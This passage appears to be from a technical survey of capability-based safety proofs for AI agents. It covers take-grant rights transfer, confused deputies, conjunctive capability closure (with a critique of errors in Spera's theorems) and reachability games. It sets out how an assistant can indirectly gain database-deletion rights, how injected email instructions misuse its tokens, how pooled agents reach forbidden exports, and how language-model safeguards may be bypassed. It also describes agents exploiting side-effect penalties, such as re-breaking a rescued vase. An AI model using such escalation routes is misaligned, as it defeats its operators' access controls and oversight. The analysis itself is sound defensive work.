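Harrison and colleagues found one such case. In a *mono-operational* system, each command performs only one operation. A command that creates an object cannot also give anyone rights over it, so new objects are hard to tell apart and a single new subject can stand in for all of them. They calculated that if there are g kinds of right, the shortest sequence of commands leading to a leak has at most g(|S₀| + 1)(|O₀| + 1) + 1 commands, where |S₀| and |O₀| are the initial numbers of subjects and objects. With four kinds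 of right, two programs and no files, the limit is 37, because programs count as both subjects and objects. An algorithm can therefore check for leaks by trying every sequence up to that length, and a more efficient one takes polynomial time for any given set of commands.

Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the analysis of this case and supplied a corrected proof. The original analysis had treated deletions as irrelevant, but a deletion can matter because entering the same right again then counts as a leak. The case has little practical use, since a mono-operational system cannot have Sam's command for creating a file and becoming its owner.

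### The take-grant model

Fixing the rules in advance gave a more useful positive result. O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, notes that in 1976, the year of the undecidability proof, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system whose safety can be decided in time proportional to its size. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) gives such a linear-time test.

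The *take-grant model* represents permissions as a graph. Each subject or object is a node, and an arrow from x to y shows which rights x has over y. Two of these rights, take and grant, control how the others spread. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives four rules, in each of which x must be a subject:

- **Take:** if x has the take right over y, x can copy any right that y has over another node.
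- **Grant:** if x has the grant right over y, x can give y a copy of any right that x has over another node.
- **Create:** x can create a new node and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** x can give up rights that it has.

Suppose the assistant has the grant right over a maintenance script, so that it can give the script access to files, and the script has the right to delete the database. The assistant has no take right over the script, so it might seem that rights can only pass from the assistant to the script. But an example of Snyder's, adapted here to the database, shows how the deletion right can travel the other way:

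| Step | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant creates a folder | The assistant has take and grant over the folder |
| 2 | The assistant grants the script a right over the folder | The script has grant over the folder |
| 3 | The script grants the folder its right over the database | The folder has delete over the database |
| 4 | The assistant takes that right from the folder | The assistant has delete over the database |

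Two subjects joined by a take or grant arrow can pass rights in either direction if both cooperate, so the test is simple when every node is a subject. A subject p can obtain a right over q exactly when some subject s already has that right and a chain of take and grant arrows connects p to s, whichever way the arrows point. To obtain several rights held by different subjects, p needs a chain to each of them. A computer can check this in one pass through the graph.

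Direction matters again when the chain passes through an object, because an object cannot apply rules. For example, two programs can use a folder to exchange rights if one can grant to it and the other can take from it, but not if both can only take from it. Snyder reports that the test for graphs with objects also runs in linear time.

The analysis so far assumes that every subject cooperates. In step 3, the script has to grant its right, and a script that only makes backups would never do so. Snyder therefore defines *theft*, in which a program obtains a right that none of its original holders grants to anyone. A subject can steal a right it lacks if and only if it could obtain the take right over a node that holds that right. In the example, no node starts with the take right over the script, and no rule can create a take right over an existing node unless some node already has one, so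 the assistant cannot steal the deletion right.

Snyder also shows how to calculate the smallest number of subjects that must take part, which he calls the *conspiracy*. Here it is two, the assistant and the script. This number is more informative to a safety analyst than a verdict of "unsafe" alone, because it shows how many other programs would have to go wrong.

*Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis, extended the model to examine an existing computer system for security weaknesses and work out how to fix them.

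### Permission and authority

A program can sometimes get information without having the right to read its source. Joe can read Data, so he can copy its contents into a file of his own and let a third program read the copy. The third program then has the information without ever getting the right to read Data. *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (1979) calls the transfer of the right itself *de jure* and the transfer of information without it *de facto*, and adds four rules to the take-grant model to cover de facto transfer.

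The nightly script described earlier is a similar case involving an action. Even the most thorough check of the assistant's permissions would not reveal that the assistant can cause the deletion by filing a request.

Miller's doctoral thesis on access control, *Robust Composition* (2006), addressed the problem that separately written programs, when combined to cooperate, may instead damage each other's work. It defined permission and authority informally. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposed formal definitions. These distinguish current authority from eventual authority, and they also distinguish bounds based on how programs are connected from bounds based on how they behave.

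A cautious answer uses only the connections. The assistant can send requests to the script and the script can delete the database, so the assistant may be able to cause a deletion. The script's code may allow a more precise answer. Deletion is within the assistant's authority if the script carries out any request, but not if it accepts only requests for backups. Spiessens and Van Roy similarly distinguish *potential authority*, everything a program could bring about by making full use of its tokens, from *actual authority*, which takes known limits on behaviour into account. An analyst who doesn't know how a program behaves has to use its potential authority, which is safe but produces false alarms.

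### The confused deputy

A program can also misuse its authority on someone else's behalf without being designed to. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident from the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. A compiler, which translates programs into a form the computer can run, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records.

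The compiler had the user's authority to write the output and its own authority to write the statistics, but no way to indicate which one it was using. Checking file names would not have solved the problem, because some users might have had legitimate reasons to write in that directory, which also contained other sensitive files. Tymshare's engineers added a way for a program to switch between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

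With capability tokens, the user would give the compiler a token for the output file instead of a name. A user without a token for the billing file could not pass one on, and the compiler would use its own token for the statistics. Unix-like systems can already do something similar. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a lecture on Hardy's case, suggests having the program that launches the compiler open the debugging file and pass along a file descriptor, a number that stands for an open file.

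Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that tokens do not prevent every attack of this kind. They define a program as free of such attacks if, for every location the attacker wants to change, either the attacker cannot affect what ends up there or the attacker could have written the same thing there directly. Tokens stop an attacker from choosing where a trusted program writes, but not always from choosing what it writes. For example, a web server with its own token for a protected database might copy a visitor's text into that database.

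As a remedy, they propose tracking the origin of each value and blocking a write to a protected location if a less trusted source has influenced it. In the small programming language they study, full tracking prevents all such attacks. But some influence is legitimate. For example, a customer's bill should depend on the size of the program the customer compiled. Programmers therefore have to mark where they accept outside influence, and the guarantee does not cover those places.

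### Least privilege and weaker tokens

The usual defence is *least privilege*, which means giving each program only the authority its job requires. This limits the damage a confused or malicious program can do, and it leaves fewer rights to pass on.

Token systems allow fine distinctions because a program can weaken a token before passing it on. Spiessens and Van Roy describe a pattern called the *caretaker*. Alice has a token for Carol and wants to let Bob use Carol's services for a while. She creates a small program, the caretaker, that forwards Bob's requests to Carol, and gives Bob a token for the caretaker only. To end the arrangement, she tells the caretaker to stop forwarding. Other intermediaries can limit Bob to a single use or set conditions.

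This partly answers the objection that limits block good actions along with bad ones. The company could withhold any direct right to delete and give the assistant a token for a small program that removes a row only if an identical row remains. The assistant could then remove duplicates but not empty the customer table. A customer's request to erase a record would still need some other arrangement, because checking that such a request is genuine is much harder than comparing two rows.

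Safety now also depends on how the intermediary behaves. If Carol ever replies with a token for herself and the caretaker forwards it, Bob has access that Alice can no longer revoke. The take-grant model is too coarse to analyse this, because it treats the caretaker as a subject that might pass on any right it has. Spiessens and Van Roy therefore describe each program by eight yes-or-no properties, such as whether it may send tokens when it starts an exchange. This gives 256 possible types of behaviour. They later refine this description to account for which other programs are involved.

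Someone also has to determine what the least privilege is. Too little authority causes bugs and too much creates vulnerabilities, and Spiessens and Van Roy acknowledge that this is hard for programmers to get right. The least privilege is harder still to determine for an assistant that has to handle whatever its users ask.

### What carries over to AI agents

These proofs apply to AI agents because, like any safety claim based on what a system can do, they hold whatever the system or its user intends. They also hold if the company replaces the model with a more skilled one, as long as the permissions and rules stay the same.

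The confused deputy problem also applies to AI agents. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by a security company, predicts that agents will produce many confused deputies and recommends capability tokens as the remedy. An assistant that reads customers' emails is at risk because it uses the company's authority while processing text from strangers. But a hidden instruction can change what the assistant does with tokens it already has, and Rajani and colleagues showed that tokens cannot stop this kind of attack. Tracking where data came from is also difficult. Once a language model has read an untrusted email, anything it writes afterwards may depend on that email, so a strict rule would block every later write to a protected location.

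The proofs also assume that the analyst knows all the rules and that the computer enforces them. In theory, nobody can forge a token, but many real credentials are passwords or keys stored as text. If the assistant can read a file containing an administrator's password and log in with it, permission to read that file works like a take right over everything the administrator can do. An access matrix that records only "read" for that file would not show this.

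Likewise, a flaw in the database server gives the real system a command that the analyst's model lacks. The proof still holds for the model, but it does not cover the extra command. A more skilled agent may find more such flaws.

Finally, the maintenance script may be a language model. An analyst can read ordinary code to see which requests it will carry out, but nobody can yet do this reliably for a language model. A cautious analyst therefore uses the model's potential authority and assumes that it may do anything its permissions allow if someone asks in the right way. On that assumption, an assistant that can write to an agent with administrator rights can delete the database.

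## Proofs about combined capabilities

A database can also be at risk when no single program can delete it. Suppose a company runs both of the language models described earlier. The first writes flawless database commands but has no login. The second sorts support tickets under an account with full rights but can't write a valid command. A tester who examines them separately will correctly conclude that neither can delete the database. But if the company connects them so that the second runs any command the first sends it, they can delete the database together.

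Deletion here requires one model's skill and the other's access. This makes it a *conjunctive dependency*, a capability available only when two or more others are present together. Safety is *compositional* if joining safe parts always gives a safe whole. The first lesson in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* is that safety is often not compositional.

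*From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (Spera, 2026) analyses such cases with a model that includes little about the agents beyond the capabilities they have and those they can gain from them. Unlike the take-grant model, which describes how programs pass rights to each other, this model describes what becomes possible once agents pool their rights and skills.

### Rules with several preconditions

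The model consists of a finite set V of capabilities and a list of rules. A rule (S, T) means that a system with every capability in S can get every capability in T. If S has one member, the rule is an ordinary arrow from one node of a graph to others. A *hypergraph* also allows arrows that start from several nodes at once, so the model is a *capability hypergraph*.

The main example is a telephone company whose agents handle customer requests. It has twelve capabilities, c₁ to c₁₂, and six rules:

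| Rule | A system that can | can also |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | classify what a customer wants (c₁) | read billing history (c₃) and query the service catalogue (c₇) |
| h₂ | classify requests (c₁) and look up customers (c₂) | read payment details (c₁₀) |
| h₃ | read billing history (c₃) and check eligibility for a credit (c₅) | apply a credit (c₆) |
| h₄ | query the catalogue (c₇) and check eligibility for a service (c₈) | add or upgrade a service (c₉) |
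| h₅ | look up customers (c₂) | log a dispute (c₄) and check both kinds of eligibility (c₅, c₈) |
| h₆ | read billing history (c₃) and payment details (c₁₀) | export account data in bulk (c₁₂) |

The forbidden set F contains bulk export (c₁₂) and changing a customer's payment method or amount (c₁₁). No rule leads to c₁₁, so an agent has it only if someone grants it directly.

Write cl(A) for the closure of a starting set A, which contains A and everything the rules can add to it. A starting set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden:

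- A is safe if and only if cl(A) ∩ F = ∅

A short algorithm computes the closure:

1. Give each rule a counter equal to its number of preconditions.
2. Put the starting capabilities on a list.
3. Take a capability off the list and subtract one from the counter of every rule that needs it.
4. If a counter reaches zero, the rule fires. Add its results to the list, unless they have been there before.
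5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list is empty.

Suppose an agent starts with c₁ and c₂. The counters for h₁ and h₅ start at one and the rest at two. The algorithm then runs as follows, leaving out the steps at which no rule fires:

| Taken off the list | Rules that fire | New capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| c₁ | h₁ | c₃, c₇ |
| c₂ | h₂, h₅ | c₁₀, c₄, c₅, c₈ |
| c₁₀ | h₆ | c₁₂ |
| c₅ | h₃ | c₆ |
| c₈ | h₄ | c₉ |

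The agent reaches eleven of the twelve capabilities, including bulk export. It is therefore unsafe, even though classifying requests and looking up customers both sound harmless.

Each capability comes off the list at most once, and each counter drops at most k times, where k is the largest number of preconditions in any rule. With n capabilities and m rules, the running time is proportional to n + mk, which is 24 in this example. A computer could still analyze a system with thousands of tools very quickly. The algorithm always finishes because no rule creates a new capability, so it avoids the undecidability that affects access matrices.

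### Two safe sets can be unsafe together

An agent with only c₁ reaches c₁, c₃ and c₇. An agent with only c₂ reaches c₂, c₄, c₅ and c₈. Each agent is safe alone, but together they start with {c₁, c₂}, the set that led to bulk export.

The general proof needs only three capabilities. Let u₁ be the skill of writing database commands, u₂ the administrator's login and f the deletion of the database. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together give f, and f is forbidden. Then:

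- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe.
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe.
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

No smaller example exists, because neither safe set can contain f and each must contain a capability the other lacks. If one set contained the other, their union would be one of the two safe sets.

If every rule has a single precondition, this can't happen. Each capability in cl(A ∪ B) was either there at the start or produced by a rule from one other capability, which was itself either there at the start or produced in the same way. This chain ends at a single starting capability, which belongs to A or to B. Whichever agent holds it could have followed the whole chain without the other. Therefore cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B), and if neither closure contains anything forbidden, their union doesn't either.

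If a diagram shows which tool leads to which using only ordinary arrows, it can't express "u₁ and u₂ together give f". Drawing an arrow to f from each of them would make each agent look unsafe on its own, and drawing neither would make the pair look safe. The analyst could add a node for "u₁ and u₂ together", but would still need a conjunctive rule to activate it only when both are present.

The theorem is easy to prove, but it rules out the common argument that a group of agents is safe just because each one was tested carefully. The company must also know that no rule combines their capabilities. The theorem doesn't imply that most combinations are dangerous, but someone has to check the particular combination, which the closure algorithm can do in one run.

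Taking the union also assumes that each joined agent can use everything the others have. That was true of the two language models only because the second ran any command it received. If it had accepted only requests to sort tickets, the pair could not have deleted the database, and the union would have given a false alarm. The formal model therefore describes potential authority, in Spiessens and Van Roy's sense.

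### Minimal unsafe sets

Adding capabilities to a set can only enlarge its closure, so any set that contains an unsafe set is also unsafe. An analyst can therefore describe all the unsafe sets by listing only the *minimal* ones, which become safe if any one capability is removed.

The telephone company has five such sets. Two are the forbidden capabilities on their own, {c₁₁} and {c₁₂}. The other three lead to bulk export through h₆, which needs c₃ and c₁₀. An agent may start with both, which gives {c₃, c₁₀}. It may start with c₁₀ and get c₃ from c₁, which gives {c₁, c₁₀}. Or it may get c₃ from c₁ and c₁₀ from c₁ and c₂ together, which gives {c₁, c₂}.

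A group of agents is therefore unsafe exactly when its members' combined starting capabilities include every capability in at least one minimal unsafe set. An analyst who lists the minimal unsafe sets in advance can check each new group against the list without going through the rules again.

Applying the test to the telephone company's own agents exposes a mistake. Spera describes three of them:

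- The billing agent starts with c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄ and c₅.
- The service agent starts with c₁, c₂, c₇ and c₈.
- The payment agent starts with c₁, c₂ and c₁₀.

The paper lists all three agents as safe and says that the billing and payment agents become unsafe when they work together. But all three start with both c₁ and c₂, which together form a minimal unsafe set, so by the paper's own rules none of them was safe to begin with. The service agent, for example, can read billing history by h₁, read payment details by h₂ and export accounts by h₆ on its own. The theorem still holds, and splitting c₁ and c₂ between two agents would have illustrated it correctly.

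A proposition in the same paper has a similar problem. It names two agents that can supposedly add a service to a customer's account only by working together, but the printed proof shows that they can't add one even together. The next two replacements in the proof fail because they don't need a partner. The fourth arrangement works, but the proof omits c₆ from its closure, though h₃ adds it. These errors suggest that closures are hard to compute by hand even with only six rules, so it is better to use the algorithm.

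The correct list also shows that keeping c₁ and c₂ apart for safety would make all three of the company's agents nearly useless, because each has to understand the customer's request and find the customer's record. Changing a rule would be better. If the database server released only the records of the customer who is asking, and limited how many customers an agent could serve in an hour, an agent could read billing and payment details without being able to export accounts in bulk. Rule h₆ would then no longer be true, and c₁ and c₂ would be safe together.

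### The same rules in Datalog

*Capability Safety as Datalog*, also by Spera, restates the model in a language for querying databases. Datalog programs consist of facts and of rules that derive new facts from them. In the restatement, each starting capability becomes a fact and each rule of the hypergraph becomes a Datalog rule. The part that leads to bulk export looks like this:

- has(c₁) ⇒ has(c₃)
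- has(c₁) ∧ has(c₂) ⇒ has(c₁₀)
- has(c₃) ∧ has(c₁₀) ⇒ has(c₁₂)
- has(c₁₂) ⇒ forbidden

Like the closure algorithm, a Datalog system applies the rules until nothing new appears. The starting set is unsafe exactly when the system derives "forbidden", and the minimal unsafe sets are the minimal sets of starting facts from which it can do so. Any Datalog program of this simple kind, without variables, can also be translated into a capability hypergraph.

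Spera concedes that the link between such hypergraph rules and logical rules of the form "if all of these, then that" is classical. The proof relies on van Emden and Kowalski's 1976 theorem that applying such rules repeatedly gives exactly the facts that follow from them. The paper also notes that older models, such as Petri nets and some planning methods, can represent joint preconditions. It claims that the exact equivalence and the results that follow from it are new. The central observation, that neither A nor B alone implies "A and B", is elementary logic, and its value here lies in applying it to groups of AI agents.

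The translation lets engineers use software that database researchers have spent decades developing to answer Datalog queries and update the answers when facts or rules change. If the telephone company adds a tool whose preconditions no agent can meet, the closure stays the same and there is nothing to recompute. The software can also record which rules it used. If an agent can reach c₁₂, the engineer gets a short derivation, h₁, h₂ and h₆, that another program can replay and that shows where the company could break the chain.

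### Checking the further theorems

The results so far are correct, except for those about the telephone company's agents. Several of the framework's further theorems are wrong, and the examples above show why.

**Diminishing returns.** The framework defines the *closure gain* of a set B as the number of capabilities that B adds to what a system can already reach:

- f(B) = |cl(A ∪ B)| − |cl(A)|

It then claims that closure gain is *submodular*, which means that a capability never adds more to a set than to any of its subsets. If so, two capabilities together could never gain more than the sum of their separate gains. In the three-capability example that proves the central theorem, adding u₁ or u₂ alone to the empty set gains 1, but adding both gains 3, because the third capability, f, comes with them. Since 3 is more than 1 + 1, closure gain is not submodular.

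The framework uses submodularity to guarantee that a greedy method, which always adds the capability with the largest immediate gain, achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible gain. Without submodularity, the guarantee fails. Suppose w₁ and w₂ each unlock one further capability, while u₁ and u₂ unlock nothing separately but together unlock another 98. An analyst who greedily adds two capabilities will choose w₁ and w₂ and gain 4, counting the two added, but u₁ and u₂ would have gained 100. Someone looking for risky additions might rank them by what each unlocks alone, which would put u₁ and u₂ at the bottom.

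**Hardness of recognising a minimal unsafe set.** The framework includes the claim that deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete. That would make it one of the hardest problems in a large class for which nobody knows a fast general method. *Capability Safety as Datalog* repeats the claim and attributes it to results from database theory.

But the definition gives a fast method. To check {c₁, c₂}, we compute its closure and see that it contains c₁₂. We then remove each member in turn and see that the other is safe alone. For a set with b members, this takes b + 1 runs of the closure algorithm, one for the whole set and one for each member removed. If the problem were coNP-complete, this procedure would prove that P = NP.

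Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can still take a very long time because there may be so many. Suppose a forbidden act has 20 requirements, and a system can meet each in two ways. That takes 41 rules, two for each requirement and one that combines them. Choosing one way to meet each requirement gives 2²⁰ sets, a little over a million, and every one is minimal. Sets that already contain some of the requirements add more. A company in this position would do better to skip the list and check a group of agents by running the closure algorithm once on their pooled capabilities.

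**Detecting new combinations.** According to another theorem, it is P-complete to decide whether conjunctive rules, which have several preconditions, let a system reach anything it could not reach through single-precondition rules. That would mean that splitting the work among many processors probably cannot speed it up much. But the problem also has a simple check. The first step is to find everything the system can reach through single-precondition rules. The second is to look for a conjunctive rule whose preconditions have all been reached but whose result has not. If there is one, the answer is yes. If there isn't, conjunctive rules can never add anything, because the check would have found the first one to do so. The first step is an ordinary graph search, which does split well among processors.

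The printed proof shows only that it is hard to tell whether a *particular* capability is reachable. *Capability Safety as Datalog* applies the same label to checking whether a system is safe, where it is correct.

The framework also defines a *near-miss frontier*, the set of capabilities that the system could safely acquire and that are each the only missing precondition of some rule. According to the First-Step Lemma, this frontier contains every new capability the system can safely acquire.

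In the three-capability example, a system with no capabilities can safely acquire u₁, because u₁ enables nothing without u₂. But the frontier is empty, because the only rule is missing two preconditions, not just u₁. The mistake in the proof is to infer from the closure's growth that some rule must have fired. Acquiring a capability enlarges the closure even if no rule fires, because the closure then includes that capability.

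This error affects the framework's main constructive result, the Safe Audit Surface Theorem. The audit surface is a list that inspectors of a system can use, containing the permitted capabilities the system reaches through conjunctive rules, the near-miss frontier and a fixed number of capabilities with the largest gains. According to the theorem, everything the system could safely acquire is either on the list or reachable from something on it, but the proof depends on the lemma. Suppose f is a harmless report that the system can produce once it has u₁ and u₂. If capabilities with larger gains fill the remaining places, u₁, u₂ and f may all be missing from the list. An inspector can still use the list to find some of the next steps, but can't assume it is complete. The safety check remains valid because it doesn't depend on the lemma.

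**Faster updates.** *Capability Safety as Datalog* claims that updating the audit surface after a small change can be faster than recomputing it, by a factor that grows with the size of the system. Its proof uses a family of systems in which recomputing supposedly requires running the closure algorithm once for each of n unreached capabilities, to rank them by their gains. But in these systems the starting set already reaches every capability, so none of those runs are needed. This family therefore doesn't establish the claim, though local updates may well save time in other systems.

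### How often tools depend on combinations

The theorems do not show how common conjunctive rules are in practice. Spera reports that 42.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 39.4 to 45.8) of 900 recorded *trajectories*, the sequences of tool calls an agent makes during a task, contained at least one conjunctive dependency. The trajectories come from two public collections of tasks for tool-using models, ToolBench (47.4 per cent) and TaskBench (36.5 per cent).

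The TaskBench figure is more reliable because that collection includes graphs showing which tools depend on which. ToolBench has no such graphs, so the study inferred the dependencies with its own rule. The rule looks for a capability that appeared after several others and that no chain of single-precondition rules could explain. Two people also labelled 50 of the ToolBench trajectories by hand. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is high, but it measures how well the two people agreed with each other, not how often the rule is wrong. The study acknowledges that the rule may systematically count too many dependencies or too few.

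Replications on two more collections, AgentBench and Gorilla, were still pending. AgentBench should be especially informative because some of its tasks state the preconditions of each action, so researchers can compare the rule's labels with the correct ones. Spera, who reported the figures, works for the customer service AI company Minerva CQ and likely has a commercial interest in the method, which makes independent replication more important.

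Even if the 42.6 per cent figure is accurate, it is weak evidence of danger. A tool that books a hotel room may need both a date from a calendar and a card number from an account, which is an ordinary conjunctive dependency. The study counts such dependencies whether or not they lead to anything forbidden, and it states that its results do not show that any safety incident occurred.

The two companion papers describe the numbers less carefully. Spera introduces the 42.6 per cent as dependencies "of precisely this type" directly after describing two safe agents that together reach a forbidden goal. *Capability Safety as Datalog* presents the trajectories as sessions at the telephone company, and treats another figure, 38.2 per cent, as the share of conjunctive sessions in which two safe sets combined to reach something forbidden. In the study, that figure is the rate at which a simple planning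 program mistakenly started a step before all its preconditions were met, not a rate of unsafe combinations.

Experiments with real models have also found combinations that could do what no single member did. *Unsafe Only in Combination* develops a way to measure the extra risk when a tool-using agent has access to untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out, all at the same time.

### What the model assumes

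The closure depends on an accurate and complete list of rules. A false rule may raise a false alarm, and a missing rule may lead the analysis to declare a dangerous system safe. If h₆ were deleted from the telephone company's table, the analysis would declare every starting set safe unless it contained c₁₁ or c₁₂, but the agents, the database and the risk of a bulk export would not change.

Analysts can also easily mistake what a step needs for what is enough to achieve it. In the model, a rule's preconditions are *enough* to get the result, but a workflow diagram or a record of tool calls usually shows what a step *needs*. A company's software may always classify a request before it reads the billing history, but a system that can classify requests can't necessarily read billing histories, because that takes permission to use the billing database. The rule h₁ seems to contain this mistake,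 which is partly why so many starting sets at the telephone company turn out to be unsafe. Taking rules from recorded trajectories, as the 900-trajectory study did, carries the same risk.

The formal model also treats each capability as either present or absent. This suits permissions, which an account either has or lacks, better than skills. An AI system that writes a working database command once in a hundred attempts has to count as either able or unable to write one. A safety analysis should probably count it as able, since it can try many times, but counting every weak ability as present would soon make almost everything reachable.

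The model also doesn't include probabilities. Bulk export from c₁ and c₂ takes three rules. If each rule worked 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, an attempt would succeed about 73 per cent of the time, but at 1 per cent each, only one attempt in a million would succeed. The closure is the same in both cases. *Capability Safety as Datalog* says that its model cannot represent uncertain rules, capabilities whose meaning depends on context, or capabilities that someone can take away.

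That last omission affects how the model treats safeguards. Because adding a capability never makes a closure smaller, no node can stand for a monitor that blocks exports or a caretaker that stops forwarding requests. The analyst has to represent such a safeguard by removing or rewriting a rule, which assumes that the safeguard works. For a database server with fixed permissions, someone can check that assumption by reading the configuration and the code. If the safeguard is a language model told to refuse suspicious requests, removing the rule assumes that no request will get past it.

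## Mathematics of reachable states and outputs

A closure lists everything a system can eventually get, but not when the system gets it or when it becomes too late to prevent that. Control engineers study both questions because they work with aircraft, robots and other machines whose condition changes from moment to moment. They describe a machine by its *state*, such as a car's position and speed, and write an equation for how the state changes under each setting of the controls.

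The *forward reachable set* contains every state the machine can reach from its starting states after a given time. The *backward reachable set* contains every state from which the machine can end up in a chosen target. In safety work, the target is usually a set of failures, which serves as the forbidden set. A reachable set covers only the end of the period, while what engineers call a *tube* covers the whole period. Safety analyses normally use tubes because a crash can happen partway through.

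Suppose a car is d metres from a wall, moving towards it at v metres per second, and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs v²/(2 × 5) metres to stop. At 20 m/s that is 400/10, or 40 metres, so the car can't stop in time from any state with less room than that. A car 30 metres from the wall at 20 m/s has not hit anything yet and its brakes work, but it will hit the wall at 10 m/s even if it brakes immediately.

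The lost states (d < v²/10) are the backward reachable tube of the crash. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) defines such a tube as the states from which failure is inevitable under some worst-case disturbance, whatever the controls do. A safeguard has to keep the car out of the whole tube, because once the car is inside, the controls can no longer prevent the crash.

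### Adding an opponent

The road may be wet, so the car's braking deceleration could be anywhere between 4 and 5 m/s². A cautious engineer assumes 4, which raises the stopping distance at 20 m/s to 50 metres. The worst conditions are harder to identify for more complicated machines, so engineers treat the uncertainty as an opponent in a game.

Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, give the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. Player 1 controls one aircraft and tries to avoid the other, while Player 2 controls the other and tries to get too close. Let g(x) be the distance from state x to the failure set, counted as negative inside it, and let G(t, x) be the distance at the end of the game if it starts from x at time t and both play as well as possible. The game ends at time 0. G then satisfies the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation*:

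- ∂G/∂t + max_a min_b ∇G · f(x, a, b) = 0, with G(0, x) = g(x)

Here f is the rate at which the state changes when Player 1 chooses a and Player 2 chooses b, and ∇G · f is the effect of that change on G. Player 1 maximizes this effect and Player 2 minimizes it. A computer solves the equation backwards from the end of the game. If G(t, x) is negative, Player 2 can cause a failure from x whatever Player 1 does. The solution also gives Player 1's best action in every other state.

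At each instant, Player 2 can respond to Player 1's current choice but not to future ones. If Player 1 is a pilot and Player 2 is the wind, this means assuming the worst possible gust for whatever the pilot has chosen, even though wind doesn't actually respond to the pilot. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) uses the same convention and describes the resulting notion of safety as conservative.

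The main obstacle is the amount of computation, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 grid points per variable, the car's two variables need 10,000 points, but six variables need a trillion. Bansal and colleagues describe ways to split large problems into smaller ones when the system has a suitable structure.

### The AI as the opponent

In these games the controller is on the engineer's side. This is easy to see in a version with separate time steps, which *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) writes as

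- V(s) = min{h(s), max_a V(f(s, a))}

where h(s) is negative in failure states and f(s, a) is the next state after action a. The maximum assumes that the controller always picks the safest action. That is reasonable for an autopilot that engineers have designed to avoid collisions, but it assumes the good motives that a claim of safety by ability is supposed to do without.

To bound an untrusted AI, the analyst has to replace the maximum with a minimum, which assumes the AI picks the most dangerous action available. But with enough time, even a car a kilometre from the wall then counts as unsafe, because the driver can drive into the wall. The model therefore also needs a safeguard that people trust and that can resist the AI. The safeguard is Player 1 and the AI is Player 2.

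Suppose an AI drives a car and an automatic brake checks the distance ahead once a second. If the car is going 20 m/s and can accelerate at 3 m/s², it can cover 21.5 metres and reach 23 m/s before the next check. It would then need another 52.9 metres to stop, so the brake must take over if a check at 20 m/s finds less than 74.4 metres remaining. A careful driver would need only 40 metres. The extra 34.4 metres are needed because the brake can't assume the AI will drive carefully, and they would shrink if the brake checked more often.

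Work on language models has mostly used the version in which control inputs are chosen to avoid failure. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025), the states are a model's internal representations of prompts and unfinished answers, and failure is a harmful answer. The backward reachable tube contains the representations that lead to harm under every available control input. A classifier trained on safety datasets can supply the boundary of the failure set, but the accuracy of the analysis is then limited by how well the classifier identifies harmful answers.

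### Penalties for closing off options

AI safety researchers have also used reachability to discourage side effects. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. If its designers reward it only for crossing a room quickly, it may break a vase on the way, and they cannot list every such mistake in advance. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues proposed penalising the agent for making states harder to reach in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018).

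They define the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x as the largest expected value of γ^N that any behaviour can achieve, where N is the number of steps it takes and γ is at most 1. If γ is 1, then R is simply the best probability of ever getting there. The agent's current state is s_t and the *baseline*, the state used for comparison, is s′_t. The *relative reachability* penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

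- d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

The agent receives its ordinary reward minus β times this penalty, so a large enough reward can still justify an irreversible action, such as breaking eggs for an omelette.

A room with three vases, each either whole or broken, has eight possible states if everything else is ignored. With γ = 1, breaking one vase makes four states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking all three makes seven unreachable, for a penalty of 0.875. An older measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives a penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the others.

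Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability on a small grid in which a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, and the agent can push it back later. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting state, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The older measure therefore treated the routes alike, and the agent took the shortest one. With relative reachability, it took the longer one, because a box in a corner makes more states unreachable.

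The choice of baseline caused other problems. When the baseline was the starting state, an agent in a grid with a sushi conveyor belt took a dish off the belt to stop a person from eating it, since eating is irreversible. When the baseline was the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing for just that step avoided both behaviours.

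Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised the idea from reaching states to achieving goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most reward of type i that the agent could collect in the long run after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then:

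- Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|
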